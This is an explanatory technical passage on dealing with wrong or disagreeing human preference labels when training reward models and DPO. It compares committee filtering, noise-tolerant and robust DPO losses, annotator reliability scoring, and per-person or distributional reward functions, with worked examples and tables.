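A committee removes labels its members disagree with, including correct ones. If 70% of annotators choose the neat program that crashes on an empty list, and the committee also favours neat code, the filter removes the labels of the 30% who found the bug, and all the remaining labels favour the wrong program. On a matter of taste, the same filter would turn a 73 to 27 split into unanimity, and the reward model would learn a very large reward gap instead of a gap of 1.

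The published tests might not reveal this. The reward model that scored the answers in Yeh and Li's study wasn't on the committee, but it may favour the same kinds of answers. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good labels each method removes, because nobody knows the correct label for every pair.

Reward models trained on the same dataset have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, which contradicted about a quarter of Anthropic's labels. They then sorted the pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on other pairs from the dataset. Labels that were mostly mistakes could explain this result, but so could labels from people with consistent but unusual tastes, because the researchers had selected those pairs for contradicting the rest.

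### Training with an assumed error rate

A noise-tolerant loss keeps every label but assumes that annotators have reversed a share ε of them. If P is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the probability of seeing that label is

(1 − ε)·P + ε·(1 − P)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. The loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues derive differs from it only by a constant. With ε = 0, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

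In the ordinary loss, each label pulls on the reward gap with a force of 1 − P. In the noise-tolerant loss, the force is

(1 − 2ε)·P·(1 − P) / [(1 − ε)·P + ε·(1 − P)]

One annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying. Trained reward models scored that reply 5.86 points lower than the advice, on average. Under the ordinary loss, the label's gradient with respect to this gap would have a magnitude of 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. With ε, the assumed rate of wrong labels, at 20%, the magnitude drops to 0.008, because the label is much more likely to be a mistake than a real preference.

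The discount isn't available at the start of training, when the gap is still 0. At that point the label's gradient has a size of 0.30, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary loss. The label can be discounted only after the model has learned from other labels what a good answer looks like.

Robust DPO, an earlier method, also assumes an error rate but treats the pair quite differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

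[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

The table compares the forces when ε is 20%:

| Gap in favour of the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Noise-tolerant loss | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| −5.86 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

Robust DPO trains the model more strongly towards a wrong label than the ordinary loss does. It also trains the model more strongly towards correct labels, so the errors cancel out across the dataset as a whole but not on any one pair.

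Both methods worked well against random reversals. When 40% of Anthropic's labels were randomly reversed, Llama's win rate was 85.6% with the noise-tolerant loss, 84.4% with robust DPO and 69.8% with ordinary DPO. On the Reddit summaries, the win rate was 77.2% with the noise-tolerant loss and 56.1% with ordinary DPO, but 82.9% with Dr. DPO, another robust method.

The developer still has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation, well below Gao and colleagues' range. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that setting ε too high does no harm, but they assume that one answer in each pair is certainly better. If people really split 73 to 27, the loss treats the minority's preference as a mistake, just as a committee can. Minimising it with ε at 20% gives the majority's answer a probability of 88%, and with ε at 27% or more, a probability of 100%.

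A single error rate is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead fits a model of how likely each pair's label is to be wrong. In its tests, ordinary DPO was among the methods most sensitive to wrong labels, corrections that assume a fixed error rate were moderately resilient, and the new method did best.

### One error rate for everyone, each person or each label

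Luo and colleagues point out that the formula with ε also covers annotator scores. If each annotator has a separate ε, it becomes Chen and colleagues' model of pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator's reliability is 1 − ε. Luo and colleagues go further and estimate a weight for each label. Labels that match the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep their full weight, while labels that strongly contradict them lose some weight and may even count in reverse.

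In simulations where only clear-cut labels were wrong, 91% of the labels that the method marked down were real errors. The method was much less precise with a language model, where it marked down 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At least half of the labels it marked down were therefore correct.

The trained models still beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, winning 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels reversed. But a rival method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also improved on ordinary DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't be the whole reason for the gains.

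Reversed labels are hard to identify partly because one label carries little information. Suppose the true reward gap is known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even the best possible test of whether it is reversed will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. To identify every reversed label among 20,000 pairs, the gaps would have to be about 10. This is a strong argument for scoring annotators when carelessness is the problem, because 200 labels from one annotator provide 200 pieces of evidence about the same person.

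### Ten careless people or a few mistakes from everyone

Suppose 100 annotators each label 200 pairs, and every pair has a right answer. In one case, ten of them click at random and the other 90 are always right. In another, everybody reads carefully but errs on a random 10% of items. The developer has a committee of reward models that picks the right answer on 90% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. The table shows how many wrong labels remain after each remedy:

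| Remedy | Ten people click at random | Everyone errs on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 20,000 (5%) | 2,000 of 20,000 (10%) |
| Remove the ten people who agree least with the committee | 0 of 18,000 (0%) | about 1,750 of 18,000 (9.7%) |
| Remove every label the committee contradicts | 100 of 17,200 (0.6%) | 200 of 16,400 (1.2%) |

Removing annotators handles random clicking better than removing labels. A careful annotator matches the committee on about 180 of 200 pairs, and a random clicker on about 100. Chance typically moves these totals by only 4 and 7 pairs respectively, so the two groups are easy to separate. Removing labels also works, but it discards 1,900 correct ones.

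When all annotators make the same share of mistakes, removing some of them is almost useless. The ten lowest scorers were mostly unlucky, and their replacements would be no better. Removing labels eliminates 90% of the errors but also discards 1,800 correct labels. A noise-tolerant loss with ε at 10% also suits this case and keeps every label. It works less well with the random clickers, because a single rate of 5% is too low for them and too high for everyone else. A separate ε for each annotator would fix that.

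Both remedies can fail if everyone errs on the same 10% of items. Annotators who all miss the same bug have equally good records, and a committee that misses it too will approve their labels. The developer then needs a check that doesn't depend on the annotators or the committee, such as running the code.

No published study appears to compare removing annotators with removing labels on the same preference data. RGPO, Huang and colleagues' method, combines elements of both, since it scores annotators and then drops the pairs it infers to be ties.

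*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) made a related comparison on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It removed the least reliable label for each item, based on either the annotator's overall reliability or their estimated reliability on that item. Using the item-specific estimates improved the results most. This is some evidence against giving each annotator a single score, but the study never removed all of an annotator's labels.

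MultiPref identifies its annotators, so researchers could use it for a fair test on preference data by removing a tenth of the labels according to annotator score, committee vote or random selection. They should also check whose preferences each trained model serves, because Fleisig and colleagues and Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering annotators can change the result as well as clean the data.

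### Separate reward functions

None of these remedies is suitable when people want different things. Suppose 73% of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 27% always prefer short ones. An ordinary reward model predicts a 73% chance that any given annotator will choose the detailed answer, which is right on average but doesn't match any individual annotator, and its average loss is 0.58. If the developer trains one reward function for each group, with reward gaps of 3 between detailed and short answers in opposite directions, the average loss falls to 0.05.

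The developer may know the groups in advance, for example from a survey, or may find them by clustering the labels, as Chhan and colleagues did in simulation.

Other methods give each person a reward function. Liu and colleagues describe one in which the reward is

r = vᵀ·Θ·φ

Here φ is the language model's numerical representation of the prompt and answer, v is a list of numbers describing the annotator, and Θ is a matrix that turns v into weights on the features in φ. The method restricts Θ so that annotators' preferences can differ only along a few dimensions, such as how much they like detail or warmth. The model can then use what it has learned from similar people to predict the preferences of an annotator with few labels.

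Learning one such taste takes few labels. A developer needs about ten pairs that differ only in length to tell an annotator who chooses the longer answer 73% of the time from one who chooses it 27% of the time, with a 5% risk of error each way. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so the number needed in practice is higher. MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per annotator, which might be enough to learn a handful of broad tastes but not an annotator's views on every subject.

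Separate reward functions also limit the harm from careless annotators. Someone who clicks at random gets a flat function, with every gap close to 0, and their labels affect other people's functions only through shared parts such as Θ. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer to save time looks like one who prefers detail, and a group that misread the instructions looks like a group with different values. Gold questions are still useful for catching both.

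A chatbot also needs a way to choose whose reward function to apply. It can learn a regular user's tastes, but with a new user it has to use an average or ask them.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts how much people differ over an answer as well as how much they like it on average. Suppose one pair contains two nearly identical requests for clarification, and every annotator's reward gap between them is close to 0. Another pair contains two partisan answers, and half the annotators have a gap of 3 while the other half have −3. An ordinary reward model would predict a gap of about 0 for both pairs. A distributional model would also predict a spread of about 0 for the first pair and 3 for the second. The developer could then ignore the first pair and, for the second, train the chatbot to present both sides.

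With one label per person, the developer can't distinguish these two pairs, because both produce an even split. The developer also has to show people the same pair again, follow the same people across similar pairs, or let them say they have no preference.

In some models, including the one in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, error depends on both the annotator and the item. A developer can then treat an annotator as a good judge of code but a poor judge of medical advice, and keep the good labels.

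One annotation task can call for several of these methods. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a method for each. For example, annotators comparing two summaries of an article could mark factual errors in one step and say which summary they prefer in another. The developer could then remove annotators or labels that get the facts wrong and still keep every opinion about length.
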